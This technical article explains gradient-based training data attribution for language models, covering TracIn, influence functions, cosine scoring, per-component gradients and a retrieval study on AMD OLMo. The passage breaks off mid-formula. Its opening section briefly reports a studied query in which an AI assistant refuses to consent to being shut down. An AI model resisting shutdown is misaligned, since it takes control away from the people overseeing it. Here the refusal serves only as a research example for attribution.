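# Gradient-based training data attribution for language models, and why full-parameter gradients can explain single outputs poorly

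## How gradients are used to rank training examples

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples are responsible for what a machine-learning model does. With a language model, the question is usually about one piece of text, such as a false statement or a passage that looks copied. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an output of interest and scores every training example by its importance to that output. The highest-scoring examples serve as an instance-level explanation, which explains a single output by naming the training examples that supposedly influenced it. The output being explained is called the query.

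One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-ranked training passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages mostly just shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing". If the scores are sound, the two lists suggest quite different sources for the refusal.

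Most methods that scale to models of this size score a training example by comparing gradients. The natural default is to compare them over all of the model's parameters, but this can work poorly. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found that in one retrieval test, comparing full gradients identified the expected training example little more often than chance, while comparing a small part of the same gradients did better.

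### Leaving one example out

The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Statisticians call this leave-one-out influence. Koh and Liang (2017) start from this counterfactual in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, but they avoid retraining because doing it for each removed example is "prohibitively slow".

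Leave-one-out is slow because it needs a separate training run for each document. The chip company AMD (2024) trained AMD OLMo, an open one-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards, on 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 64 of its own processors. At the 12,200 tokens per second per processor listed in AMD's model card, one run takes about 19 days. Fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, is much shorter. AMD used roughly 7.7 billion tokens for it, so a single pass at the same speed would take under three hours. Testing a thousand fine-tuning examples one at a time would still occupy all 64 processors for nearly four months.

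Retraining without a single example can also miss the influence of duplicated documents. If the training set contains several copies of a document, deleting one may change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal. Methods that train on many random subsets avoid this problem, but according to Park and colleagues they require thousands or tens of thousands of trained models. Gradient methods try to estimate an example's effect from a model that has already been trained.

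### Loss, parameters and the per-example gradient

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Its loss on an example measures how badly it predicts the text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. In fine-tuning, an example consists of a prompt and an answer, and *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines the example's loss in the usual way, as the average loss over the answer's tokens only.

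The per-example gradient holds one number for every parameter: the rate at which this example's loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Taken together, the numbers form a vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Training steps the other way. With parameters $\theta$, learning rate $\eta$ (the step size) and a training example $z$, one step of plain gradient descent is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z;\theta).$$

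The gradient of $z$ therefore describes how another training step on $z$ would change the model's parameters. Two examples with similar gradients would change the parameters in similar ways, which is the whole reason for ranking one by its gradient's similarity to the other's.

### From one training step to the TracIn score

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this idea into a score, which they named TracIn. They ask how much the loss on the query $q$ falls when the model takes a training step on $z$. For a small step, the change in any smooth function is close to its gradient multiplied by the displacement:

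$$L(q;\theta_{\text{new}}) - L(q;\theta) \approx \nabla L(q;\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta).$$

The displacement is $-\eta\,\nabla L(z;\theta)$, from the training step above. Substituting it gives

$$L(q;\theta_{\text{new}}) - L(q;\theta) \approx -\,\eta\,\nabla L(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta).$$

The dot on the right is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the product is positive, the step on $z$ lowers the query's loss, which makes the query's text more probable. Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive product a proponent and one with a negative product an opponent.

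A model with two parameters can illustrate this. The query's loss is $\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2$ and both parameters equal 1, so the query's gradient is (2, 1). The learning rate is 0.01. Three training examples have the gradients below.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with (2, 1) | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
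| A | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.040 | −0.040 | 0.80 |
| B | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.030 | +0.030 | −0.60 |
| C | (10, −10) | 10 | −0.100 | −0.085 | 0.32 |

The prediction is nearly exact for A and B. It overshoots for C, whose gradient is so large that the step is no longer small.

Training takes many steps, and an example may come up several times. Ideally one would add up the effect of each step that used $z$, but that means replaying the training run. Pruthi and colleagues instead use checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that developers save along the way, and add up the products there:

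$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q;\theta_i).$$

Suppose that at a second checkpoint the query's gradient is (1, 1), A's is (1, 1) and C's is (2, −4). A's score rises by 0.02 to 0.06 and C's falls by 0.02 to 0.08, so C still ranks higher.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. They compared the predicted change in loss with the actual change at each step and found a correlation of 0.978. Language models depart from the derivation in ways that this test did not cover. For example, the derivation assumes one example per training step, but real training uses batches. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic, though Pruthi and colleagues handle batches by giving each example its share of the step.

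The optimizer is a more serious problem because developers train language models with AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales every parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The displacement is therefore no longer a multiple of $z$'s gradient. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped single examples from single steps, finished the training run, and compared the true effects with estimates from a relative of TracIn that also follows an early step's effect through the later ones. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.37 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.73 when it modelled AdamW. For Llama 3.2-1B, the figures were 0.33 and 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.16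 and 0.28 at the highest, so modelling the optimizer correctly does not make the estimate reliable when the steps are large. For a related family of scores, *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.11 between contributions computed for plain gradient descent and the true contributions under Adam.

Many people who want an explanation also have only the finished model and no checkpoints, so the sum shrinks to a single term. Pruthi and colleagues warned that this could be noisy, since gradients become tiny once training has converged. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that attribution should then instead estimate how the finished model would respond to further training. First-order scores, which use only gradients, were sometimes good estimates of this response,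 but they got worse as the amount of further training grew.

### What the Hessian adds

The older gradient method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning. It asks what would happen to the fully trained model if example $z$ had counted for slightly more in the training loss. The answer for the query's loss is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = -\,\nabla L(q;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\hat\theta),$$

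where $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on $z$ would lower the query's loss. Multiplying by $-1/n$, for $n$ training examples, gives the predicted change in the query's loss if $z$ were absent.

Without $H^{-1}$, this is the TracIn product, apart from the sign and the learning rate. The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. The example $z$ can shift the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving them would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data, but it can shift them much further where the loss is flat. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the gradient's components along sharply curved directions and enlarges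 those along flat ones before the comparison, which can change the ranking. In the toy model, if the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, C changes from the strongest proponent to an opponent.

The formula assumes that training reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. A neural network's loss is not convex, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks the influence function matches leave-one-out retraining poorly and instead approximates a more local quantity.

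The Hessian is also very large. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 1.18 billion parameters it would fill about 5.5 million terabytes. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by repeatedly computing its product with a vector. Grosse and colleagues replace it with a structured approximation, EK-FAC, which let them apply the method to a model with 52 billion parameters.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

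The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it can be large because the vectors point in similar directions or because either one is long. Example C in the table has the highest dot product of the three because its gradient is long, even though it points far from the query's direction.

Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

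$$\cos(q,z)=\frac{\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)}{\lVert\nabla L(q)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for gradients in opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for gradients in the same direction. By this measure, A ranks first. For a single query, only dividing by the length of the training example's gradient can change the ranking, because the length of the query's gradient is the same in every comparison.

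Ranking by cosine similarity stops training examples from dominating the results just because their gradients are large. Pruthi and colleagues found that misclassified training examples had high loss, and therefore large gradients, and appeared as strong proponents or opponents for many unrelated queries. They filtered these examples out by hand to get readable lists. Hinterleitner and colleagues choose cosine for the same reason. However, TracIn's dot product estimates a change in loss, and gradient size matters to that estimate because an example with a larger gradient moves the parameters further in a step of plain gradient descent. Cosine no longer estimates the change in loss and measures only how closely the directions of two gradients match.

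### The parts of the full gradient

The gradient can be written as a single list of numbers, but in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, those numbers belong to separate weight matrices with different jobs. These matrices are the model's components.

The embedding turns each token into a vector, which has 2,048 numbers in AMD OLMo. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. Its query and key projections produce vectors, and how closely these match determines how much one position takes from another. (This query is unrelated to the query being explained.) The value projection produces the content passed along, and the output projection feeds the result back into the main stream. The MLP works on each position separately.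 Its gate and up projections each expand the vector, to 8,192 numbers in AMD OLMo. The gate's result scales the up projection's result entry by entry, and the down projection returns the product to the original width.

An earlier master's thesis, Hinterleitner (2025), in *Select or Project?*, counts the parameters of the fine-tuned AMD OLMo exactly:

| Component | How many | Parameters in each | Share of all parameters |
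|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 103,022,592 | 8.8% |
| Attention query, key, value, output | 4 in each of 16 layers | 4,194,304 | 22.8% |
| MLP gate, up, down | 3 in each of 16 layers | 16,777,216 | 68.4% |

The total is 113 components and 1,176,764,416 parameters. The matrix that turns the last layer's vectors into word probabilities is not counted separately, because this model reuses the embedding matrix for it.

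Each component has its own gradient, a matrix of the same shape as the component. Hinterleitner writes out each matrix row by row as a vector, so the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) become (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6). Joining the 113 vectors end to end gives the full gradient.

Since the pieces do not overlap, the dot product of two full gradients is exactly the sum of the 113 component dot products. Cosine similarity does not add up so simply. One has to sum the dot products first, sum the squared lengths separately, and divide at the end. Written out for the components $c$, the full cosine is a weighted sum of the component cosines:

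$$\cos(q,z)=\sum_{c}\frac{\lVert q_c\rVert\,\lVert z_c\rVert}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}\,\cos(q_c,z_c),$$

where $q$ and $z$ now stand for the two gradients and $q_c$ and $z_c$ for their pieces. The weights depend on gradient length alone. A component whose gradients happen to be long has a large say in the result, whether or not its cosine can tell a relevant training example from an irrelevant one. Dividing out the overall length, as cosine similarity does, leaves this imbalance inside the vector untouched.

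### Cost, and the usual shortcuts

At four bytes per number, one full gradient of this model takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. The dataset in Hinterleitner's thesis has only 988 examples, but storing their gradients and those of 988 queries would take about 9.3 terabytes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls it infeasible to compute and store a full gradient for every document at the scale of large language models.

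Two methods avoid storing full gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, in which each token contributes the product of two much shorter vectors: the input to the matrix and the error signal passed back to it. The method computes the exact dot product of two gradients from these vectors, without building either gradient. For one of AMD OLMo's MLP matrices, the vectors take less space than the gradient if the text is under about 1,640 tokens. However, the method compares every token of one text with every token of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Hinterleitner and colleagues instead compute the gradients, keep only the 113 component dot products for each pair of examples, and discard the gradients.

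With either trick, searching a large training set repeatedly still takes a lot of compute. *Traceprop* (2026) estimates that preparing a finished model for attribution takes one or two extra passes over the training data, which is often more compute than the fine-tuning itself. So in practice, researchers shrink the gradient in one of two ways.

One option is to compress the whole gradient, usually by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Liu and colleagues ran several gradient methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four processors, using projection where the software allowed it. Reading the stored vectors back can still be slow. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that this step takes around 96% of the time needed to answer a query, and shortens it by storing each projected gradient in a more compact factored form.

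The other way is to use the gradients of some components and ignore the rest. Pruthi and colleagues did this when they introduced TracIn, taking gradients from only the last layer in their main image test and the last fully connected layer in their text example. Grosse and colleagues keep only the MLP matrices. Others keep the final layers or the word embedding. Some use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it. With a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 33,000 parameters instead of the 4.2 million in one AMD OLMo attention matrix, which reduces the size of the gradient by the same factor.

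These choices cannot all be best for the same task, and Hinterleitner and colleagues observe that researchers have often made them ad hoc, with little systematic testing. Researchers made many of them for convenience. Pruthi and colleagues, for instance, applied the influence function to only the last layer because computing the Hessian of the whole network was infeasible.

### Scoring a ranking

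Testing such a choice requires queries whose right answer is known in advance, such as a reworded training example that should lead back to its original, or a fact that only certain documents state. Two measures from search engines summarise how well a method ranks the expected examples. Recall at k is the share of them that appear among the top k results. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the position of the first expected example. If three queries have one expected example each, at positions 1, 4 and 10, recall at 5 is two thirds and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.45. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, reports both and offers them as a stand-in when a model is too large to retrain many times. They measure whether a method finds the expected example, but not whether that example changed the model.

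Researchers usually compare such rankings with BM25, a standard search formula that involves no language model. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives each repetition of a word less weight than the last, and corrects for document length. BM25 takes almost no compute, so researchers also use it to shortlist candidates before they compute any gradients. Hinterleitner and colleagues do this, then use gradients to find the right example among five candidates that BM25 scored as close in wording.

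## A retrieval test of the full gradient

Hinterleitner and colleagues at the University of Vienna designed the five-candidate test to compare the full gradient with smaller stand-ins without retraining any model. The full gradient's score depended almost entirely on who wrote the answer in the query.

### Building the queries

Hinterleitner and colleagues tested AMD-OLMo-1B-SFT, the fine-tuned version of AMD OLMo, because its training data is public. From the fine-tuning data, they used LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They removed conversations with several turns, which left 988 examples, each with one prompt and one answer.

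They turned each example into two queries. For the paraphrased query, they instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword the prompt and the answer separately while keeping the meaning. For the model-generated query, they kept the reworded prompt and had AMD OLMo write its own answer, so the two queries differ only in the answer. The loss is computed only on the answer, so the prompt affects the gradient only as context.

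Hinterleitner's thesis prints one example in full. The prompt is about whether brain cells can migrate over long distances.

| Version | Prompt begins | Author of the answer | Main claim of the answer | References cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Can brain cells move?" | LIMA contributor | Yes, and some kinds migrate over long distances | 7 |
| Paraphrased query | "Are brain cells capable of moving?" | GPT-4o-mini, rewording the original | The same | The same 7 |
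| Model-generated query | "Are brain cells capable of moving?" | AMD OLMo | Yes, but only over short distances | 0 |

AMD OLMo's answer contradicts the original on the point the prompt raises. It also ends with a row of hash signs and a one-sentence final answer, a layout the original does not have.

For each query, BM25 picks the five most similar of the 988 originals. If the correct original is not among them, it replaces the fifth, so each query has one correct candidate and four wrong ones. This cuts the number of gradient comparisons per query set from 976,144 to 4,940. Hinterleitner considered five candidates enough because, in early trials on small subsets, the correct original consistently had one of the highest scores of all. Those trials used paraphrases, but the same limit was also applied to the model's own answers.

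The score is the cosine similarity of the two full gradients, computed on the finished model. A query succeeds only if the original scores higher than the other four candidates, so guessing would succeed one time in five.

### The two results

The full gradient found the original for 981 of the 988 paraphrased queries (99.3%). The margins can be wide. For the brain-cell paraphrase, the dot product of the embedding gradients alone was 2.13 with the original and −0.08 with another candidate.

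On the model-generated queries, accuracy was 0.218. Hinterleitner and colleagues call this marginally better than chance, but it may not be better at all. For someone guessing on 988 queries, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{988}}\approx 0.013,$$

so 0.218 is only 1.4 standard errors above 0.20. The full gradient found about 215 originals. Guessing would find about 198 on average, and would reach 215 or more roughly one time in eleven. The data fit a true accuracy anywhere between about 0.19 and 0.24. (This treats the queries as independent, which is not quite right because some of them share candidates.)

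Most of the seven failures on paraphrases come from faulty paraphrasing. At least four involve prompts that contain an instruction, such as a request to translate a short German text about a train arriving in Frankfurt. GPT-4o-mini carried out the instruction instead of rewording it, so the "paraphrased" prompt is the English translation. The model therefore has to predict a translation from German in the original example, but a rewording of English text already in the prompt in the query. The two answers are still similar, but the thesis suggests that the change of task moved the query's gradient towards other English examples. Because the queries were defective, 0.993 if anything slightly understates how well the gradient does on proper paraphrases.

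The model-generated queries contain the same faulty prompts, but seven queries out of 988 are too few to explain a fall of 0.775. Because the prompts are identical in the two sets, the answers must be the cause.

### Dilution by weak components

Hinterleitner and colleagues explain the low score by dilution, in which components that carry little information about the right example obscure the ones that carry more. Their evidence is that a small subset of components, chosen for its accuracy, reached about 0.36 on the same queries.

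This can explain only part of the loss. In their results, dropping the weak components recovers about 0.14 of the 0.775 that was lost, and even that is probably too high because they chose the subset using the same queries they scored it on. The best subset still failed to retrieve the original nearly two times in three.

The full gradient included the same 113 components when it was tested on paraphrases, and retrieval there was almost always correct, so weak components evidently do little harm when the signal is strong. The model's own answers may produce unusually long gradients in the uninformative components, which would give those components more weight in the cosine, but the study does not report gradient lengths by component. Otherwise, dilution matters only when the signal is already weak, and that weakness needs another explanation.

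### Other sources for the answer

The original may not have shaped the new answer. If it didn't, a method that ranked it no higher than the other candidates would be correct.

LIMA was a very small part of the model's training data. AMD fine-tuned the model first on Tülu 2, a collection of 0.66 billion tokens that includes LIMA, and then on about 7 billion tokens of other instruction data. Even if all 988 examples filled the model's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, they would make up less than 0.03% of the fine-tuning tokens. Before fine-tuning, the model had trained on a much larger amount of general text, which presumably included a good deal about neurons.

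The brain-cell answer fits this explanation. Its central claim is the opposite of the original's, it cites none of the seven references, and its closing layout must have come from elsewhere. But one printed answer cannot show how common this is, and the study does not report how often the model's answers agreed with the originals.

Some evidence also suggests that a fine-tuned model's behaviour need not depend on the examples that most resemble it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the fine-tuning data that matched a behaviour often had very little effect on OLMo models. Those experiments tested broad habits, such as using bold type, so they are only loosely relevant to an answer about brain cells.

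### Gradients that average to zero

The other possible explanation applies even if the original did shape the answer. It is a standard result in statistics that when a model samples text from its own probabilities, the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to exactly zero over the texts it could have produced.

Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so averaging over all possible answers gives

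$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The loss, summed over the answer's tokens, is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, so its gradient averages to zero as well.

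Suppose a model with one parameter, the log-odds of "yes", answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. The loss gradient is −0.2 when the answer is "yes" and +0.8 when it is "no", so the average over sampled answers is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Each answer's gradient is nonzero, but it reflects only which answer was sampled.

Averaging the loss over the tokens instead of summing it changes only the length of the query's gradient, which does not affect the ranking. What matters is the query gradient's dot product with each candidate's gradient after scaling the candidate's to length 1. Write $g(y)$ for the query's gradient, $u_o$ for the original's scaled gradient and $u_j$ for that of another candidate. The original outranks that candidate when

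$$g(y)\cdot(u_o-u_j)>0.$$

This margin averages to zero over sampled answers because $g(y)$ averages to zero and the vector $u_o-u_j$ does not depend on the sampled answer. No training example can therefore have a positive average margin over another, however much it influenced the model.

Accuracy can be above chance even when the average margin is zero. In the toy model, an original that teaches "yes" would beat a candidate that teaches "no" in 80% of draws, by a small margin, and lose the other 20% by a margin four times as large. Such lopsided results are less likely with long answers. The identity holds for every token, given the text before it, so each token adds an amount to the margin that averages to zero. In a 200-token answer, amounts of equal size and random sign typically add up to about 14 times the size of one (the square root of 200), compared with 200 times if they all had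 the same sign. Unless a few tokens dominate the sum, positive and negative margins should be about equally common.

A LIMA answer was written by someone else, and the model systematically assigns too little probability to parts of it, such as the name of a particular researcher. The gradient points towards correcting those errors. A close paraphrase keeps many of those parts, so its gradient is similar. The model's own samples contain no such systematic error, because on average the model assigns its own text exactly the right probabilities.

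This explanation is an inference from the identity. Hinterleitner and colleagues do not raise it, and none of their experiments tests it. Their component scores are compatible with it, since the identity holds for each parameter separately and should therefore weaken the signal in every component. On the model-generated queries, average accuracy by component type ranged from 0.198 to 0.256. The highest is far enough above 0.20 that some signal must remain.

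The identity holds exactly only if the model samples each token from its full distribution, and neither the paper nor the thesis reports how AMD OLMo's tokens were selected. According to *Text generation strategies*, the Hugging Face library used for the thesis defaults to greedy search, which always takes the most probable token. In the toy model, greedy search would answer "yes" every time, so the gradient would always be −0.2 and an original that taught "yes" would always score highest. If AMD OLMo's outputs were generated this way, sampling noise could not explain the collapse, which would strengthen the case for another source.

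However, the default settings also limit the prompt and answer together to 20 tokens, and the printed answer is much longer, so at least one setting must have differed from the default. The usage example in AMD's model card samples from the 50 most probable tokens, restricted further to those that cover 95% of the probability. With those settings, the average gradient would not be exactly zero, but the argument would still roughly apply.

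One control that would help separate the explanations is to have GPT-4o-mini answer the reworded prompts without seeing the originals, which would give new answers that AMD OLMo had not sampled. If the full gradient then found the originals, sampling noise would be the likely explanation. If it still scored near chance, the simpler conclusion would be that a new answer has too little in common with the original, whichever model writes it. Averaging the gradients of more AMD OLMo samples would not help, because the average tends to zero.

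A sampled answer's gradient is correct for that exact text, even if it is mostly noise for finding the original. TracIn estimates which training steps would make those particular words more probable, and much of the wording is accidental. One sampled answer may therefore be a poor way to investigate why the model produces the claim that brain cells move only short distances, however it is worded.

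### Is the test a fair minimum requirement?

Hinterleitner and colleagues argue that a method for explaining outputs must distinguish training examples that influenced an output from those that did not. They test this with a retrieval task in which the method must find the original of a reworded training example. The thesis adds that a useful explanation should still hold after superficial changes of wording, and it assumes that a faithful paraphrase has a similar influence to its original. Failing the test would therefore be a reason to distrust a method, though passing would not prove that it finds the true causes of an output.

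This is reasonable for paraphrases. If a method cannot match a text with a close rewording of it when there are only four alternatives, there is little reason to trust its explanation of a subtler case. The test also takes little compute. Computing the dot products for one query set took about four hours on Nvidia H100 processors, while a retraining test needs at least one new training run.

The argument is much weaker for the model's own answers because it assumes that the original example influenced the answer, which nobody checked. One of the other candidates might have influenced it more, since BM25 chose them for their similar wording. The score of 0.218 therefore shows that the full gradient does not retrieve the example that supplied the prompt, but not that it fails to find influential examples.

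The score of 0.993 is also less informative than it looks, because a method could pass the test without using the model. The brain-cell paraphrase shares seven references and most of its technical terms with the original, so a plain text comparison might well match the two. BM25 would have been the natural baseline, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often BM25 itself ranked the original first.

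Similar texts probably have similar gradients in any competent language model, including one that never trained on either of them. AMD released the model from before fine-tuning, so it would be easy to repeat the paraphrase test on that version. If accuracy stayed near 0.99, the test would be measuring how similarly the model processes two texts, and the result would depend little on training on LIMA.

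Hinterleitner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one dataset and used only the final checkpoint. With more candidates, random guessing would succeed less often and the paraphrase task would be harder, so neither accuracy applies directly to a search through a whole training set.

### Earlier tests of this kind

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal, Song and Jia, 2025) ran a test much like the paraphrase half of this one. It took rewritten versions of training texts and checked how highly different methods ranked the originals. According to Hinterleitner's thesis, both influence functions and the paper's own gradient-based score still ranked the originals very high, even when the texts were completely rewritten, and BM25 did worse. This suggests that gradients can match texts on more than shared words. The Vienna study's 0.993 on paraphrases agrees with this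 result, but its result on the model-generated set, which it added to the test, does not.

Hanawa and colleagues had already proposed minimum requirements for explanations by similar examples in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2021), working with classifiers. One of their tests replaces the trained model with a randomly initialised one and checks that the explanations change. Others check that the explanatory example belongs to the same class or subclass as the input. Cosine similarity between gradients performed best among the measures they compared. The randomisation test addresses the weakness of the paraphrase test, because a method that only compares texts would give the same explanations for both models and fail.

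Akyürek and colleagues (2022) came closer to showing that the expected examples changed the model, by fine-tuning it on facts it had not known. They then asked it about those facts and checked whether attribution methods pointed to the new examples. Hinterleitner and colleagues consider this extra training infeasible for large language models, but it gives good reason to think that the expected examples mattered, which the model-generated queries do not.

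## How components and layers differ in what their gradients carry

One component's gradient can clearly identify the right training example and still barely affect the full gradient's score, because of how cosine similarity combines the parts of a gradient. Hinterleitner and colleagues say this kind of dilution caused the full gradient's poor results on AMD OLMo's own answers.

### Long gradients outweigh informative ones

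The full cosine is a weighted sum of the components' cosines, where each component's weight is proportional to the product of its gradient lengths in the two examples. If one component's gradient is three times as long as another's in both examples, its cosine gets nine times the weight.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, whose gradients have the same lengths in the query and in both candidates, the original and a wrong one (the distractor).

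| Component | Gradient length | Weight | Cosine with original | Cosine with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Full gradient | 3.16 | | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The distractor scores higher overall, although A's cosine is 0.6 higher for the original and B's is only 0.1 higher for the distractor. The original would score higher if B's gradients were less than about 2.4 times as long as A's, or if the two cosines counted equally, which would give the original 0.45 and the distractor 0.20.

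Whether the full score is wrong here depends on what it is used for. The dot products are 1.7 for the original and 2.0 for the distractor, so a small step of plain gradient descent on the distractor would lower the query's loss more than the same step on the original, because it would move B's parameters further. Dilution makes the full gradient worse at finding the expected example, but the full gradient can still correctly rank the two examples by their effect on the loss.

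In real models, some components contribute far more than others. In Hinterleitner's thesis, the dot product between the brain-cell paraphrase and its original is 2.13 for the embedding, but only 0.12 for the first layer's key projection and 0.08 for its query projection. All three were higher for the original than for the other candidate listed, so the imbalance did no harm here. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reports that gradient size is concentrated at the output layer and that its distribution across layers hardly changes when the model is fine-tuned on a new task. The imbalance therefore seems to come mostly from the model rather than the fine-tuning data. The paper also warns that a large gradient does not guarantee useful retrieval.

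### What each component retrieves

Hinterleitner and colleagues repeated their five-candidate test with one component at a time and averaged the results over the 16 layers. The thesis also reports how closely each component's scores agreed with those from the full gradient.

| Component type | Accuracy, paraphrased queries | Accuracy, model-generated queries | Agreement with full gradient, model-generated queries |
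|---|---|---|---|
| MLP gate | 0.992 | 0.256 | 0.536 |
| Attention query | 0.976 | 0.255 | 0.298 |
| MLP up | 0.991 | 0.247 | 0.545 |
| Attention output | 0.992 | 0.245 | 0.639 |
| MLP down | 0.993 | 0.235 | 0.629 |
| Embedding | 0.993 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
| Full gradient | 0.993 | 0.218 | 1 |
| Attention key | 0.916 | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Attention value | 0.980 | 0.198 | 0.615 |

Nearly any component works on paraphrases. On the model's own answers, six of the eight component types beat the full gradient slightly. The standard error for a single component is again about 0.013, and averaging over layers may not reduce it much, since the layers probably fail on many of the same queries. The gate and query projections score clearly above the chance level of 0.20, but the key and value projections do not. The value projection's score of 0.198 is well within the sampling error of 0.20, although Hinterleitner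 and colleagues describe it as worse than chance.

Scores for single components in single layers vary more than the averages, ranging from about 0.18 to 0.33 in Hinterleitner's thesis. If all 113 components performed at chance, the best would still score about 0.23, so the strongest ones do carry some signal. One well-chosen matrix scores nearly as high as the best subset, which reaches 0.36.

Hinterleitner and colleagues conclude that a component's function matters more than its parameter count. The embedding has six times as many parameters as an MLP matrix but scores lower, and the four attention projections range from 0.198 to 0.255 even though they are all the same size.

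The agreement column shows which components the full score tends to follow. For each component, the thesis takes the cosine similarity between its scores and the full gradient's scores across all pairs of query and candidate. The value projection agrees closely with the full gradient but retrieves nothing. The attention query projection is among the most accurate types and agrees much less. Across the eight types, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy is about 0.07. This fits the dilution explanation, in which weak components largely determine the full score. This evidence is indirect, because two lists of mostly positive scores can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the candidates differently.

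It is still odd that the sum does worse than most of its parts. If the components' errors were independent, summing all 113 gradients would cancel much of the noise and raise accuracy. Either a few components with large gradients and little signal dominate the sum, or the components' errors tend to be correlated. Correlated errors are plausible because all 113 gradients come from the same sampled answer, whose accidental wording affects all of them. If the errors are correlated, reweighting the components can help only to a limited extent.

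Accuracy also varied with layer depth, but again only for the model's own answers. It was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered near the end, where only the MLP matrices and the attention query projection did well. Hinterleitner and colleagues suggest that the middle layers process more abstract meaning, which no longer links a new answer to one specific original.

*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* found a similar dip using a measure that does not involve an expected example. In the Pythia and OLMo model families, the cosine between two examples' gradients varied less from pair to pair in the middle layers than near either end. When all pairs are about equally similar, their similarity provides little basis for ranking examples. But the greater variation in the outer layers may not be useful, so this result does not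 show that those layers rank examples correctly.

### The cancellation effect

Before these results, researchers had often used only the last layer to save computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that this was a poor choice, and recommended the word embeddings instead.

They were worried about parameters that receive large gradients from many examples but hardly move, because the gradients point in opposite directions. Such parameters add large numbers to every influence score even though training barely changed them. For a set of parameters $W$, Yeh and colleagues define the cancellation ratio as

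$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_i \eta_i\sum_z\lVert\nabla_W L(z;\theta_i)\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert W_{i+1}-W_i\rVert},$$

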